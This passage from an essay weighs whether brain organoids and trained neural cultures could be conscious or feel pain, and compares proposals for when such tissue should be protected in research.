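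The mutation's effect doesn't change this. People with the mutation feel more pain because a stronger signal reaches a brain that can turn it into pain, whereas in the assembloid that signal reaches only a small piece of cortical tissue.

An organoid might still feel pain without an incoming signal. The bioethicist Andrea Lavazza notes that organoids lack the senses through which a brain responds to its surroundings. *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain* reports a reply from a researcher named Boyd, who says that an organoid with the right internal circuits wouldn't need a signal from outside. People who have lost a hand can feel severe pain where it used to be. So whether a cortical organoid or a pain pathway can feel pain depends on what the rest of the tissue can do, not merely on whether it has sensory neurons.

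Milford and colleagues blur this difference when they compare DishBrain with human embryos. They say that the British committee behind the 14-day limit relied on human origin, the potential to feel pain and the potential to produce an individual human being, and that DishBrain arguably meets two of these criteria. The human cultures do meet the first. But Milford and colleagues support the claim about pain by noting that the culture responds to stimuli, which the assembloid also does.

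### Missing parts, and what training adds

Most specialists think today's organoids aren't conscious, which *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology* describes as the prevailing view internationally. Hank Greely explains in Undark that an organoid is a basic part of a larger whole, as a broom closet is part of a skyscraper. A typical cortical organoid has no thalamus to exchange signals with and no brainstem to keep it awake.

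Operations for severe epilepsy provide the best evidence that these missing parts matter. Surgeons sometimes disconnect most of one side of the cortex from the rest of the brain but leave its blood supply intact. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans* (2025), Colombo and colleagues found that the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while patients were awake. This cortex is far larger and better organised than any organoid and spent years as part of a conscious person. If it still falls into something like deep sleep when isolated, a few million immature cells are unlikely to be awake. The slow waves make experience in the disconnected cortex less likely but don't rule it out, since people sometimes report dreams after deep sleep.

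The argument that organoids could be sentient relies on how closely they resemble developing brains. After two and a half months, cells in cortical organoids resemble those of a fetus in the middle of pregnancy, and older organoids produce electrical rhythms rather like a preterm baby's. Undark reports that organoids more than nine months old have some features that brain cells normally acquire after birth. But a cell can mature without the organ around it maturing. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* also notes that some researchers doubt a preterm baby's brain activity is complex enough for consciousness.

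The lack of a body is a separate objection. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), Croxford and Bayne argue that consciousness depends on embodiment and on representing things, and that an organoid with no sensory input or motor output has neither. Dehaene and Naccache also list the lack of a body and of a lasting memory for events as reasons for caution in comparing an AI model with a human mind.

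People who are paralysed from the neck down, and people who are dreaming, have experiences with little or no bodily movement, so consciousness can continue without movement. But their brains developed in bodies and still regulate them, so these cases don't show that consciousness can arise in tissue that never had a body.

Training matters more to the objection about disembodiment than to any of the others. Lavazza and others once argued that organoids deserved less moral concern because they had no inputs or outputs, but a culture trained in a closed loop has both. An argument against consciousness in disembodied organoids therefore doesn't automatically apply to trained cultures.

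The electrodes may not give the culture much of a body. Although the people who wrote the encoder meant the pulses to represent a ball, they do so for the culture only if it uses them to deal with something. A body also has to keep itself alive, and much of what we feel, such as hunger, thirst and breathlessness, concerns that task. Controlling a simulated paddle involves no such task. Training provides only part of what is missing, and that part has the least obvious connection with feeling good or bad.

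Brett Kagan and his colleagues make a related point about blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see. If even people can respond usefully to a stimulus without consciously seeing it, a neural culture's useful responses are weak evidence of experience.

### What should trigger protection

Since nobody can be certain that an organoid isn't conscious, some writers apply a precautionary principle. In the version that Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues discuss, we should treat human brain organoids as conscious if we don't know whether they are and treating them as unconscious might harm them. But we may never know, and taken literally, the principle would cover every human organoid and perhaps the living tissue that surgeons remove from brains. A more useful proposal would need to specify what evidence is enough.

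In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (2019), Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu suggest treating an organoid as potentially conscious once it has developed as far as the brain of a fetus at about 20 weeks. Researchers could still use it, but only if the expected benefits justified the possible harm and the research couldn't be done with unconscious material. They would also have to use as few organoids as possible and avoid giving them more mental capacity than the research required. Organoids that might develop more advanced abilities would need stricter protection.

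The 20-week threshold gives a laboratory a definite date to plan for, but it is hard to apply. A one-year-old cortical organoid contains cells well past the 20-week stage but has no brainstem. The threshold covers much current research if it refers to the cells, but no organoid has reached it if it refers to the whole brain.

Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning put more weight on structure, because organoids can't show feelings through behaviour. Their *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (2021) argues that we should look for neural features that credible theories link to sentience, without waiting for scientists to agree on one theory. Birch develops this idea in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), where an organoid becomes a "sentience candidate" if it grows or is connected to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial device that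 did the same job would also count. Society would then have to take precautions proportionate to the risk, and Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research takes the most permissive approach. Its 2021 guidelines require no specialised review for neural organoids in a dish, because the society saw no biological evidence that they were conscious or felt pain. The society does advise researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together. The 2025 revision dealt mainly with embryo models.

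| Proposal | What triggers protection | What it then requires | Role of training or task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koplin and Savulescu | Development comparable to a 20-week fetus | Justification by benefits, no unconscious substitute, minimal harm | Advanced abilities call for stricter protection |
| Birch and Browning, with Birch's later book | Features that credible theories connect with sentience, especially a working brainstem | Precautions in proportion to the risk | Not a trigger by itself |
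| Stem-cell society's guidelines | No fixed threshold, but long maturation and assembly call for attention | Ordinary oversight for now | Not a trigger |
| *Playing Brains* | Possible capacity for conscious suffering | Limits on the number and type of neurons, the applications and the duration | Training is a possible source of harm |

These proposals give different results for the pain-pathway assembloid. It joins several organoids, so researchers following the society's guidelines would pay attention to it, but it isn't a sentience candidate by Birch's main test because it has no brainstem that regulates arousal. The brainstem seems the better trigger for caution, because the evidence connects its regulation of arousal with being awake and with feeling. That test could still miss an organoid that felt something through another mechanism, so Birch and Browning's broader advice to consult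 several theories is worth keeping.

A high score at a task should not trigger protections. A hydrogel improved at Pong, and the Braille system's classifier did about as well without any organoid. A rule based on scores would protect systems with good software and overlook a suffering organoid that performed poorly. Tal Sharf's group at UC Santa Cruz plans to develop benchmarks for organoid intelligence and use them partly to watch for signs of consciousness. These could help if they measure how the tissue learns, including whether it detects the kind of patterns Melloni and Dehaene describe, and if the results lead researchers to examine the tissue more closely.

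Some people would make protection increase with the degree of consciousness. Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, rejects this way of assigning moral status and research protections. It is also risky in practice, because we have no agreed scale of consciousness for organoids and a creature with very simple experiences might still be in severe pain.

We can't tell from training whether neural tissue is sentient, but if it is, training determines much of what happens to it, so training deserves regulation. Milford and colleagues want research like DishBrain "strictly curtailed" until scientists agree on how to measure consciousness. This seems too strong for flat cultures of cortical cells, because much of the argument depends on the disputed link between uncertainty and feeling. Kagan's team also points out that stopping the work would have drawbacks,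 since organoids may help treat diseases that cause real suffering.

Less burdensome precautions are easier to justify. A laboratory could limit session length, use regular pulses or rest as feedback when these work as well as random pulses, and record all the stimulation a culture receives. It could avoid joining trained cortex to a brainstem or a pain pathway unless an outside committee had approved the reason. Melloni wants an international body to regulate organoid research, with public involvement. Such a body could set these limits for companies that rent out cultures as well as for universities.

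Any such rules should cover mouse tissue. Laws that protect laboratory mice generally don't cover mouse organoids, because organoids aren't animals, and most of this debate leaves them out because they aren't human. If a mouse organoid with a working brainstem could suffer, neither fact would be a good reason to leave it unprotected.
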